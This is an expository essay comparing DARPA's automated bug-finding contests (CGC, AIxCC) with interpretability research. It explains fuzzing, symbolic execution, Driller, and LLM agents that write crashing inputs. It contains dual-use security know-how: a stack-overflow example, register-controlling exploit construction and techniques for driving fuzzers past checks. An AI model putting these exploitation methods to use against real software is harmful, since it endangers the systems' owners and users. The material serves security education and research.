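# Targeted and exhaustive analysis: what automated bug-finding competitions achieved, and the comparison with automated interpretability

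## The two competitions and the two kinds of question

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran two public competitions, the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) from 2014 to 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. DARPA calls the entrants cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find security flaws in programs, prove that the flaws exist and repair them, all without human help.

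Both contests required a CRS to find particular bugs, but not to give a full account of what a program does. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between looking for one kind of fact about a neural network and trying to describe everything in it. Some of them already think of a network as a sort of compiled program. How far the contests can inform that choice depends on what the CRSs did and on how similar programs and networks are.

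### Source code, binaries and crashes

People write programs as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java. For C, a compiler translates that text into instructions for the processor, and the resulting file is a binary. Here is a small function in C that greets a visitor by name:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
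}
```

The second line sets aside 16 bytes of memory under the label `buf`. The third copies the name into them, one byte per letter, and adds a zero byte to mark the end. "Ada" takes four bytes, so it fits. But the function never checks the length. A name of 16 letters needs 17 bytes, so the copy overwrites one byte of whatever lies next to `buf`, and the program will probably carry on normally. A name of 500 letters overwrites far more, including, on a machine without special protections, the address where the program should resume after `greet` finishes. The processor then jumps to a meaningless address and the operating system kills the program, which is called a crash.

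An attacker who chooses those 500 bytes carefully can supply a meaningful address instead and so take over the program. A mistake that an attacker can exploit in this way is a vulnerability, and a crash is often its first visible sign.

Compilation removes most of what made the function readable. A typical released binary no longer contains the labels `name` and `buf` or the declaration that `buf` holds characters. The number 16 survives only indirectly, in an instruction that reserves memory. An analyst who has only the binary must work out from the instructions that a buffer exists, and then where it begins and ends.

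### One input against all inputs

The 500-letter name settles the question of whether some name makes `greet` write outside `buf`. Anyone who has the program can run it on that name and watch it fail, without trusting whoever found the name or knowing how they found it. In logical notation, the claim that such a name exists is ∃x P(x), meaning that at least one input x has the property P. Both contests called an input that triggers a bug in this way a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

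The claim that `greet` stays inside `buf` on every name has the form ∀x Q(x), and no single run can establish it. Trying every name is infeasible, since there are 26¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁴¹, names of exactly 100 lower-case letters alone. Establishing the claim takes an argument that covers all names at once. Suppose a programmer repairs the function by adding `if (strlen(name) > 15) return;` before the copy. Every name that reaches the copy now has at most 15 letters, so it needs at most 16 bytes and fits. This argument is short because the function is tiny, and such proofs take much more work for real software.

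This small proof shows only that the copy stays in bounds. It does not establish whether the greeting is correct. The repaired function ignores visitors with long names, and judging whether that is acceptable requires a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do.

Targeted analysis means looking for one kind of fact about a program, such as an input that crashes it, and stopping once it is found. Exhaustive analysis means establishing something about all inputs or all components. Anyone claiming to have done it has to state which of the two it covers, and for what property. The difference matters because someone could write a correct sentence about each of the thousand functions in a program and still not know whether any input crashes it.

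A targeted search can confirm a bug by finding an input that crashes the program, but it can't show that no input does so unless it covers every case. A failed search is some evidence that no such input exists, though how much is uncertain. If a machine tries a billion names without a crash, that establishes only that those names caused no visible failure.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), wrote in *House Rules* that such a contest would be unnecessary if a technique existed that could list every exploitable vulnerability in an application. Because no such technique existed, they treated security as relative and measured it by whether concrete attacks succeeded. They chose an input that provokes bad behaviour as the "most indisputable" proof that a vulnerability exists.

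### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA opened the contest in June 2014 with 35 registered teams. It was modelled on capture the flag, a game in which human security experts defend their own copies of some software while attacking everyone else's. Competitors would have to reverse engineer software the organisers had created, which means working out how it operates without its designers' plans (DARPA, 2014).

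The software ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux and deliberately made incompatible with everything else. An ordinary Linux program can make several hundred kinds of request, called system calls, to its operating system. LegitBS's *CGCABI*, the technical documentation, lists seven for DECREE programs: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, give memory back, and get random bytes. Because there were no files or other devices to account for, a CRS could model a program's surroundings almost completely. The programs themselves could still be intricate, and included a chess game, a particle physics simulator and interpreters for whole scripting languages.

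The qualifying round took place on 3 June 2015. Each system had 24 hours to work on 131 binaries it had never seen, all with embedded vulnerabilities. The systems received no source code, but a few of the binaries came with a short recording of network traffic that hinted at their purpose. For each binary, a CRS could return a replacement with the flaw repaired and a PoV, which in this round meant an input that crashed the original through an illegal memory access or an illegal instruction.

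Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The event lasted eleven hours, although DARPA (2016) put the competition itself at "more than eight hours". It ran in 96 rounds, during which the organisers could add and retire binaries. Each CRS kept its own copies of the programs running, and could replace them with repaired versions and filter the network traffic that reached them. It could also download its rivals' repaired binaries and send PoVs against them.

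A plain crash no longer counted. Price and colleagues describe the two kinds of PoV that were accepted. The first simulated taking control of the machine, and had to crash the program with values agreed beforehand in the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and in one other register. The second simulated data theft, and had to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data.

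DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) lists the "automated comprehension of computer software" first among five areas in which the machines should excel. But a CRS submitted only inputs, replacement programs and network filters, which the referees' computers ran, so its understanding of a program could be judged only by whether these worked.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

For its second contest, DARPA partnered with the US health research agency ARPA-H, and several AI companies supplied access to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. The programs were real open-source projects, which anyone may read and modify, with extra vulnerabilities planted in them.

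Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), drawing on the organisers' database in *SoK*, count 42 teams that entered. DARPA (2024) reported receiving "nearly 40" systems for the semifinal of August 2024. The systems worked on modified versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. Seven teams advanced to the final. lkmidas (2025), a member of one of the finalist teams, recalls that the organisers dropped the kernel for the final and used only C and Java projects compatible with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically varied inputs and watches for failures.

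The final ran for about 143 hours from late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August. Zhang and colleagues report 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score. (Two finalist teams report 55 and 60.) The 48 came from 24 code repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The repositories ranged from 16,000 lines (libexif, a photo-metadata library) to 4.9 million (Wireshark, a network analyser). Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

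Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, describe what arrived with a typical challenge:

- the project's source code, with the planted vulnerabilities somewhere inside;
- one or more harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to one part of the code base;
- scripts for building the project, including builds with sanitizers, which are checks compiled into a program that turn a silent error into a visible failure;
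- in some challenges, a "diff", the list of lines that a recent change had altered.

In a full scan, a system had 12 hours, and any bug that a harness could reach counted. In a delta scan, the system received a diff and had 6 hours, and only bugs that the diff introduced counted. There were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans.

A cyber reasoning system could submit a proof of vulnerability and a patch that edited the source code. It could also judge whether a bug report supplied by the organisers was genuine, and submit a "bundle" linking the findings that belonged to one vulnerability. The systems worked independently and did not attack each other.

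In a sample challenge released to competitors before the semifinal, the AIxCC organisers reintroduced a publicly catalogued vulnerability, CVE-2021-43267, into the networking code of version 6.1.54 of the Linux kernel. They planted 63 bugs for the final. Most were new bugs inspired by old ones, so that a language model could not simply recall the answer from its training data. Eight of the scored challenges contained no planted bug, so a system could score on them only by finding a vulnerability that the organisers had not added.

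DARPA (2025) described the aim of AIxCC as software that finds and patches vulnerabilities "in source code", whereas the CGC systems of 2016 worked on binaries. Having the source gave the later systems several advantages. Source code has names, types, comments and declared sizes, so a system can read the size 16 directly from `char buf[16]`. A repair can be a one-line edit, while a CGC system had to alter machine instructions without breaking the rest of the binary. A system with the source can also rebuild the program with sanitizers.

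The 16-letter name from the earlier example shows how much the rebuilding matters. It overwrites one byte and most likely causes no crash, so under CGC's qualifying rules it would not have counted as proof of a bug. AddressSanitizer, one of the sanitizers supplied with the C projects, surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and stops the program as soon as it touches that memory. Analysts can approximate such checks on a binary, but they have less information about where each buffer ends. Java normally prevents this kind of overrun, but the Java tools flagged other faults in the challenges, such as letting an input trick the program into running an attacker's command.

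Any difference in success rates between the two contests therefore reflects better information and very different programs as well as better technique. The form of the evidence carried over from 2016, since a PoV in AIxCC was still an input that a referee could run against the built program.

### Networks as compiled programs

A neural network is also a program in a loose sense, though nobody wrote it line by line. It turns a text or an image into numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear steps in between, and produces numbers that encode an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The intermediate results are activations, which differ with every input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation. Someone who has the network can read every weight and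 activation exactly, but cannot see from the numbers what the network is computing. An analyst with a binary is in roughly the same position.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights to algorithms that people can follow, and compares this to recovering source code from a compiled binary. Chris Olah gives the fullest version of the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022. In Olah's version, the parameters correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that executes it, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron, or a "feature direction" (a pattern across many neurons that stands for something), corresponds to a variable.

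Olah uses the comparison to address a problem of scale. The space of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand the network by going through cases. The same is true of ordinary programs, but reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of behaviour over all those inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one, and reading it requires knowing what the variables are. Reverse engineers have no variable names, so they must first work out how to divide memory into meaningful pieces, and interpretability researchers must do the same with activations. Olah concedes that many neurons have no single clear meaning, which makes the division much harder, and expects interpreting a network to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

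Olah's note is a set of intuitions, and it gives no worked example to support its claim that people can often come to understand binaries as large as an operating system. It does explain why people who study neural networks look to program analysis for guidance. The reverse engineer in Olah's comparison wants to understand how the whole program works. The CGC machines also started from compiled binaries, but they only had to produce an input that broke the program and a patched version that the input no longer broke.

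## Finding bugs in binaries: the 2016 contest

At the time of the contest, finding bugs still depended on skilled people working by hand, a process DARPA (2016) called "effectively artisanal". The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, two techniques that were already well established and that get stuck on different kinds of code.

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, was less useful in the contest. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a static analyser can sometimes establish that code is safe on every input. But it also raises many false alarms, and it doesn't produce an input that triggers the bug. The third-placed team set it aside for that last reason (Team Shellphish, 2017, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*), since even a correct warning earned nothing without a proof of vulnerability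 (PoV).

### Fuzzing

The simplest fuzzer feeds a program random bytes and checks whether it crashes. Most programs reject random bytes almost immediately, so this rarely tests the code that runs later. Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. According to Team Shellphish, all the finalists used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free coverage-guided fuzzer written by Michal Zalewski.

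AFL treats a program as a set of basic blocks, stretches of instructions that run from start to finish without a jump, and records each transition from one block to the next. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks an input from its collection and alters it, for example by flipping a few bits or splicing in part of another input.
2. It runs the program on the result and saves the input if the program crashes.
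3. If the run contained a transition that no earlier run had, it adds the input to the collection, so that later inputs can build on it.

A loop that runs 1,000 times instead of 999 is hardly new behaviour, so AFL sorts loop counts into ranges that double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It keeps an input only if its count falls into a new range.

When source code is available, a compiler can insert instructions that record which blocks run. The CGC teams had only binaries, so Stephens and colleagues ran the programs inside QEMU, an emulator that imitates a processor in software and can log each block as it executes. They also made the programs' random numbers constant, because otherwise a program could take a different path each time it ran on the same input.

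One of their examples shows where a fuzzer gets stuck. A program reads four bytes as a number and runs its vulnerable code only if the number is 19,114,957. Four bytes can hold 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values, so random guessing takes about that many tries on average, which is five days at 10,000 tries a second. An eight-byte number would take 58 million years.

Coverage records don't help here, because every wrong number takes the same path through the program, however close it is to the right one. Suppose the program instead compared the number one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each byte. AFL would keep the first input that got one byte right and build on it. If each try sets one of the four bytes to a random value, getting the next byte right takes about 1,000 tries, and the whole number takes about 4,000, or less than half a second. The bad input is equally rare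 in both programs, so the search time depends heavily on how the check is written.

### Symbolic execution and path explosion

Symbolic execution handles the four-byte check easily. The engine runs the program with an unknown, X, in place of the four bytes and works out what each instruction does to X. At the comparison, either outcome is possible, so the engine splits the run into two copies, one with the constraint X = 19,114,957 and the other with X ≠ 19,114,957. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, then returns 19,114,957 for the first copy at once.

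The method is slow, because the engine has to interpret every instruction instead of letting the processor run it, and because some sets of constraints take the solver a very long time. The splitting is a worse problem. Here is a variant of another of Stephens and colleagues' examples, which runs the flawed `greet` function from the previous section when exactly 25 of 100 input characters are the letter B:

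```c
int count = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    if (input[i] == 'B')
        count++;
if (count == 25)
    greet(name);
```

Each character may or may not be a B, so each of the 100 comparisons doubles the number of paths, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion paths a second, following every path through this six-line program would take 40 trillion years. This growth is called path explosion, and it rules out exhaustive analysis by following every path, even in tiny programs that read a moderate amount of input.

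A fuzzer handles this program better because it records how often the line `count++` runs but not for which characters, so it has at most 101 cases to distinguish. Engineers can also make a symbolic engine merge some paths that reach the same point in the code, which delays path explosion in larger programs but doesn't prevent it.

### Driller: calling the solver only when the fuzzer is stuck

Stephens and colleagues, from the Shellphish group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Driller, a tool that combines fuzzing with a solver. They distinguish general input, such as a user's name, where a wide range of values will do, from specific input, such as a command or a password, where only a few will. Checks on specific input divide a program into what they call compartments. A fuzzer explores a compartment quickly but can't get past the check at its edge, so Driller uses the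 solver there.

Driller starts with AFL alone. If AFL has tried a set number of alterations without finding a new transition, Driller counts it as stuck and passes its collection of inputs to a symbolic engine called angr. For each input, angr then does the following:

1. It fixes every byte of the symbolic input to the value in AFL's input. Each branch now has only one possible outcome, so the run follows a single path and nothing explodes.
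2. At each branch, it checks whether the other outcome would lead to a transition that AFL has never recorded.
3. If so, it briefly releases the fixed bytes, keeps the conditions that the path so far has imposed, and asks the solver for an input that takes the other side.
4. It fixes the bytes again and carries on along the original path.

AFL then adds the solver's inputs to its collection and resumes fuzzing from them. If the program that counts Bs had a second check, for an exact number, between the count and the flawed function, AFL could find an input with 25 Bs and the solver would only have to supply the number.

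Stephens and colleagues tested the design on 126 of the 131 binaries from the CGC qualifying round, leaving out five that consisted of several communicating programs. Each binary got up to 24 hours, as in the contest, with four processor cores for fuzzing and a shared pool of 64 more for the solver. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 of the binaries, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77.

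Fuzzing alone crashed most of the binaries that Driller crashed, and the solver's help added nine. AFL had failed to crash 58 binaries. On 17 of them it was still finding new paths when the time ran out, so Driller never called the solver. Driller called the solver on the other 41 but got new inputs for only 13, and AFL then crashed nine of those. In the 13 binaries with new inputs, AFL's first run had reached only about 28% of the transitions that the experiment eventually found. The solver's inputs added 15%, and further fuzzing from those inputs added the remaining 57%.

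One of the nine simulates a testing system for electrical wiring. Its first check accepts only the numbers 13,980 and 809,110, which select two modes of operation, and AFL stalled after reaching 58 basic blocks. The solver supplied both numbers. AFL stalled again at a second check, and the solver got it past that one too, which gave it access to 271 more blocks. A third call to the solver produced the codes that add a circuit breaker to the design, and AFL then found the crash, about two and a quarter hours after the start. Driller did not need to model circuit breakers, because angr only had to find numbers that satisfied the comparisons in the machine code.

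Driller also gets little help from its fuzzer, AFL, when a program checks a hash, a short value computed from the rest of the input. Almost any random change to the input makes the hash wrong, so the program rejects nearly everything AFL tries. Driller then has to use the solver at every step, and path explosion returns.

Every qualifying binary contained a planted vulnerability, but Driller found no crash in 49 of them after a full day of searching. Treating the absence of a crash as a sign of safety would have been wrong in all 49 cases. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary software, which isn't guaranteed to contain a bug, but it shows how much a capable search could miss.

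*How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), a report by the competing security firm Trail of Bits, describes a similar combination. The firm's system passed inputs back and forth between a fuzzer and two symbolic engines. Most of its crashes came from running a recorded network message through the fuzzer, then a symbolic engine, then the fuzzer again. The system proved bugs in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest count in the qualifying round. Driller's count of 77 matched that of the top-scoring team, though Stephens and colleagues call that comparison only indicative because they had extra time to refine their tool.

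### From a crash to a proof

In the qualifying round, a crash counted as a PoV. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* records that 104 teams had registered and 28 reached that round. The seven finalists had to turn crashes into one of the two stricter kinds of PoV.

A Type 1 PoV simulated a takeover. The machine had to control at least 20 bits of each of the two registers that the referees checked. Random values left by a crash would match the agreed ones about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts, so a success was very unlikely to be luck. A Type 2 PoV simulated the theft of four secret bytes.

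Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's entry, had three tools for building proofs of vulnerability (PoVs). PovFuzzer changed a crashing input one byte at a time and recorded which bytes ended up in which registers. This was fast, but it failed if the program did arithmetic on the bytes first. Rex handled such cases by tracing the crashing input symbolically, which gave a formula for each register at the crash in terms of the input. It could then use a solver to find an input that produced any required register values. Those values were set only at run time, in an exchange between the referee and the PoV, so the team included a small constraint solver in each PoV.

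The third tool, Colorguard, looked for leaks of secret data that did not crash the program. It ran the program on an ordinary input, treating only the bytes of the secret page as unknowns, and collected formulas for everything the program printed. It then checked whether anyone could work out four consecutive secret bytes from the output.

Team Shellphish write that Mechanical Phish "does not need to understand the root cause of the bug" to do any of this. It only had to determine which registers and memory the input controlled when the program crashed.

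Team Shellphish also give much of the credit to DECREE, the contest's stripped-down operating system, which many of them thought was the main reason such a contest was possible. After the final, Mechanical Phish could analyse ordinary Linux binaries only if the binaries used a very small set of system calls.

### How the final was scored

In each round, a machine earned points for every program in play. Davidson (2017), in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, slides by a member of the second-placed team, gives the formula:

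score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1, and measured whether the machine's copy of the program still worked and how much its patches slowed it down.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of the six rivals that the machine itself exploited through that program.

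A machine that left a program unchanged got 200 points for it if nobody had a working exploit, and 100 if somebody did. Exploiting two of its six rivals raised the 200 to 267, and exploiting all six raised it to the maximum of 400.

The formula gave no points for describing a program. Even a flawless account of how the chess game worked could raise a score only by leading to an exploit or a better patch.

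Installing a patch also lost points, because it set the program's availability to 0 for one round. The loss was 200 points if nobody was attacking the program. If a rival had a working exploit, the patch lost 100 points and then gained 100 in every later round, as long as it worked and didn't slow the program down. Whether to patch therefore depended on how likely an attack was, which the machines had no good way to estimate.

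### Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish

ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, built the winning system, Mayhem. Its core was a symbolic execution engine that the researchers had begun at the university in 2010. Earlier engines either followed one path through a program at a time, re-running the opening steps that paths shared, or kept every path in memory at once and ran short of memory. Mayhem combined the two methods to avoid both problems (Brooks, 2017, *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*).

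David Brumley, who led the company, describes the contest version of Mayhem in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. Mayhem ran its fuzzer and its symbolic engine in parallel, and each used the other's inputs, whereas Driller used its symbolic engine only when the fuzzer got stuck. A separate expert system decided whether a patch's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and Mayhem patched only ten programs in the final.

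Xandra came from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech. It ran on 64 computers and devoted about 80% of its resources to offence, but its distinctive strength was defence. It rewrote binaries with general protections that made a class of attacks harder, whether or not it had found a bug. One protection checked where the program was about to jump. These checks slowed the program, so Xandra used formal methods to prove that some jumps were safe on all inputs, and left those unchecked. This was exhaustive analysis of a very narrow property, one jump at a time.

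Davidson counts one case of a rival getting past Xandra's defences, on one program in one round. Team Shellphish count 14 programs on which Xandra lost data or control to a rival at some point. Both counts could be right if most of the losses came while Xandra was still running the original binary.

Ten to thirteen people, mostly graduate students, built Mechanical Phish, each spending just under three months on it. The system combined Driller with the three PoV tools. It attacked as soon and as often as it could, and tried to patch every program once.

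### What the final found

The final used 82 challenge sets, each made up of one program or a few that worked together. *DARPA CGC Recap*, a post on the Dailydave security mailing list, reports that the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of them. Most of these flaws were stack overflows, like the one in `greet`. The post identifies only one legitimate PoV against the heap, the memory that a program requests and manages while it runs, and notes that every program came with a heap design the machines had never seen.

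In at least five of the 20 sets, the machines proved a vulnerability that the organisers had not intended. This is good evidence that the machines did more than find planted bugs, and that a count of planted bugs understates how many there are to find.

The table below shows the scores alongside the record of attacks. The first three columns of figures come from Team Shellphish, and the availability ranking comes from Davidson.

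| System | Points | Sets it exploited | Sets on which rivals exploited it | Rank on availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | 7 |

The final ranking followed availability more closely than success at finding bugs. Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenge sets and lost the fewest, but came third. Mayhem won, although Davidson ranks it sixth of seven on both security and evaluation.

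Small differences in the scores mean little. Before any machine could have installed a patch, all seven were running identical programs, so their availability should have been identical too. Team Shellphish found that average availability in those first rounds ranged from 0.9824 (their own) to 0.9985. They calculate that an error of this size could have changed the order of all the teams except the winner.

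The figure of 20 sets also depends on how well the machines turned the bugs they found into exploits. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. One cause was a stray line of code that disabled exploitation for every set with more than one program. Another was a scheduling fault that the team never tracked down. So the machines probably had leads on many more than 20 sets. They still fell well short of people, and Davidson's slides list "Missed many vulnerabilities" among the lessons.

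Right after the final, DARPA announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. It came last of 15 teams, scoring 72,047 points to the winning team's 113,555.

DARPA had commissioned all of these programs for the purpose. Eißfeldt (2016) told the AFL mailing list about Driller in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, and Zalewski replied that the approach looked viable but that finding new bugs in real, well-fuzzed software would be stronger evidence.

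There was some evidence of that kind for Mayhem before the contest. Its developers had run it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. ;login: (2018), the magazine of the computing association USENIX, reports 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 new bugs, found at a cost of 28 cents each. For 250 of those bugs, Mayhem produced an exploit that would let an attacker run commands. This is targeted analysis at its most effective, since a cheap search over a very large number of programs finds thousands of real bugs even if it misses most of those in any one program. The result only partly meets Zalewski's standard, because many of the programs had probably never been tested with a serious fuzzer.

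### A system that did nothing

Brumley recalls that about 40 rounds into the final, his team noticed that Mayhem had stopped submitting anything. The organisers refused to restart it. According to Team Shellphish's analysis, Mayhem's last successful exploit was in round 49, so it won the contest despite doing very little for half of it.

An independent analyst calculated what a machine would have scored if it had connected to the game and then done nothing, using data DARPA released, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive now holds. The passive machine would have received 200 points for each program in each round, or 100 if any machine successfully exploited that program against anyone in that round. Its total of 258,500 would have put it behind Mayhem and Xandra but ahead of Mechanical Phish, in third place, which carried a prize of $750,000.

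The analyst gave two caveats. The calculation relies on the organisers' scoring of each round, which he could not fully audit. It may also be too generous, because a machine could have submitted an exploit after all its rivals had patched. Such an exploit would have failed against every rival and would not have been counted, even though it would have worked on an unpatched system.

Team Shellphish used a harsher assumption in their own estimate. Once any machine had exploited a program, they counted the passive system as exploited in every later round as well. It still scored 255,678, just enough for third place. They acknowledge that there could have been exploits nobody was able to use, but doubt that there were many, because Mayhem patched so few programs.

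The first calculation also shows how often attacks succeeded. A perfect machine would have scored 568,800, which at 400 points for each program in each round means 1,422 combinations of program and round. With no successful attacks, a passive system would have collected 200 points for each combination, or 284,400. It actually falls 25,900 short of that. Since it loses 100 points for each exploited combination, 259 combinations, or 18%, were exploited. In the other 82%, leaving the program alone was the safest choice.

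The same data show how Mayhem could stop and still win. It was 11,927 points ahead of the passive system at the end of round 39 and 11,542 ahead at the end of the contest. It had built its whole lead early, and afterwards scored almost exactly what the passive system would have.

Mechanical Phish scored less than a team that did nothing would have, mainly because of its patching policy. Its team, Shellphish, had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifying round. The actual figure was 20 of 82, or 24%. Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patches, and that it would have won with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after attacking it. The team admits that this is hindsight, and other teams could make similar claims.

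The recalculation shows that a high score in the final can't be taken as a measure of how well a machine analysed programs, let alone how well it understood them. It is poor evidence that the machines couldn't find bugs, because Mechanical Phish found and exploited more bugs than any other machine and still scored below the passive total.

### The crackaddr challenge

The organisers rebuilt several famous historical bugs for the final. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Challenge Information* describes one that was in play from round 33 to round 47 and imitates a flaw in crackaddr, a function in the email server sendmail. The security researcher Mark Dowd found that flaw in 2002 by reading the source code. The function copies an email address into a buffer and keeps a record of where the buffer ends. Certain sequences of characters move the recorded end away from the real one, and an address that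 repeats them often enough overflows the buffer.

Both search techniques have trouble finding a flaw like this. Each repetition takes the program through transitions that AFL has already recorded, so coverage does little to guide the fuzzer toward the flaw. A symbolic engine can split into separate paths at every character of the address, as in the program that counts Bs. Crackaddr had therefore become a well-known test for automated tools.

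Reports after the final credited the machines with passing the CrackAddr test. Kerner wrote in *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* that Mayhem had "helped solve" it. According to Davidson, the systems identified and patched the sendmail bug and two other famous flaws, Heartbleed and Slammer, in under five minutes.

Neither account states whether any machine produced an input that overflowed the buffer. A machine could protect a program against a bug it had never found. In the qualifying round, Trail of Bits' system found bugs in 65 programs but repaired 94, because it added a check to every memory access that it couldn't prove safe. So a patch that stopped the crackaddr overflow wouldn't show that the machine had worked out the sequence of characters that triggers it. The released scores don't show whether any machine did, either. In rounds 38 and 39, midway through the challenge's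 run, no attack succeeded on any program. This could be because every machine had patched crackaddr by then or because none had ever had an exploit for it.

If a machine did find the overflow, that was a real achievement for automated search, because simple coverage guidance fails on this kind of flaw. But the rebuilt program ran in DECREE, a much simpler environment than sendmail's, so finding the flaw there would not have shown that the same machine could find it in sendmail itself.

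## Finding bugs with language models: the 2024 to 2025 contest

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran fuzzers, as the 2016 finalists had. They also used large language models (LLMs), which take source code as text and can write new code. The teams used LLMs to give fuzzers better starting inputs, and also to pick out suspicious code and work towards it directly.

### Inputs written by a model

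A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from inputs called seeds, and good seeds let it reach code deep in the program from the start. Five teams collected seeds from public fuzzing projects before the contest, and six used an LLM to generate more during it. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code of all seven systems, found that teams generally asked the LLM for a Python script that produces inputs rather than for the inputs themselves.

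The networking tool curl shows why a script helps. Its harness takes a series of records, each with a type, a length and a value. If a fuzzer adds a byte to a value without correcting the length, the harness misreads everything after it. A script can calculate each length from its value. It can also compress data with a standard library, whereas flipping bits in a compressed file usually produces a file that won't decompress.

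Four teams also called an LLM when the fuzzer got stuck at a branch, where Driller used its constraint solver. Unlike the solver, an LLM may be wrong, but the fuzzer can run the LLM's suggestion immediately, so a mistake wastes little time.

### Starting from a suspect place

The more direct approach has three steps:

1. An LLM, often helped by static analysis tools, lists places in the code that may contain a bug, and a second pass discards the unlikely ones.
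2. An agent tries to write an input that makes the program reach the suspect line. (An agent is an LLM running in a loop, which can call tools such as a code search or a debugger and receives the results.)
3. The agent adjusts the input until the bug causes a visible failure.

Five teams built agents that wrote proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), and three of those teams gave steps 2 and 3 to separate agents. Static analysis was little use in the 2016 contest because a warning without a PoV earned nothing. In the 2024 to 2025 contest, it could supply candidate bugs, since an agent might turn a warning into a PoV.

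curl's maintainer describes one of the bugs planted there in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). The organisers added code that reads a header called X-Powered-By from a web server's reply and copies its value into a 64-byte buffer. A longer value overflows the buffer, as a long name does in `greet`. An LLM that reads the new code can name the copy as a suspect. To reach it, the input has to contain a valid server reply with that header. To trigger it, the value has to be longer than 64 bytes, and AddressSanitizer then stops the program.

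If the agent gets the reply right but makes the value only 60 bytes long, the input fails as a PoV but is an excellent seed, because a fuzzer only has to lengthen one field. For this reason, five teams passed their agents' inputs, including the failed ones, to the fuzzers. Three teams also gave their agents the fuzzer's coverage records. If a fuzzer had reached a suspect line without triggering the bug, the agent could use the fuzzer's input and skip the second step.

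### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, used as many methods at once as it could. On C projects it ran three fuzzers in parallel (AFL++, libFuzzer and LibAFL), because each does well on different programs. It also used directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the code. It was the only finalist to use symbolic execution, which it applied to one concrete run at a time, much as Driller had.

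Kim and colleagues divided Atlantis into largely independent modules, so that one failure would not stop the rest. Their logs record 118 inputs that passed the organisers' checks, many for the same bugs. About 71% of the inputs came from a module that worked on both C and Java and used LLMs in several ways to produce them. The module specialised in C supplied 15% and the one for Java 13%. These shares are approximate because some of the logs were lost.

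For Buttercup, Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed steps and used an LLM only where conventional tools fell short. Buttercup ran libFuzzer on C and Jazzer on Java, with an LLM adding test cases to both. The agent that wrote PoVs also decided what to attack, because Buttercup had no separate step for listing candidates. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models, believing that cheaper ones would be good enough if the task was divided well. Buttercup sent its models 12.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text), three times as many as Atlantis, but spent less on LLMs than Atlantis did.

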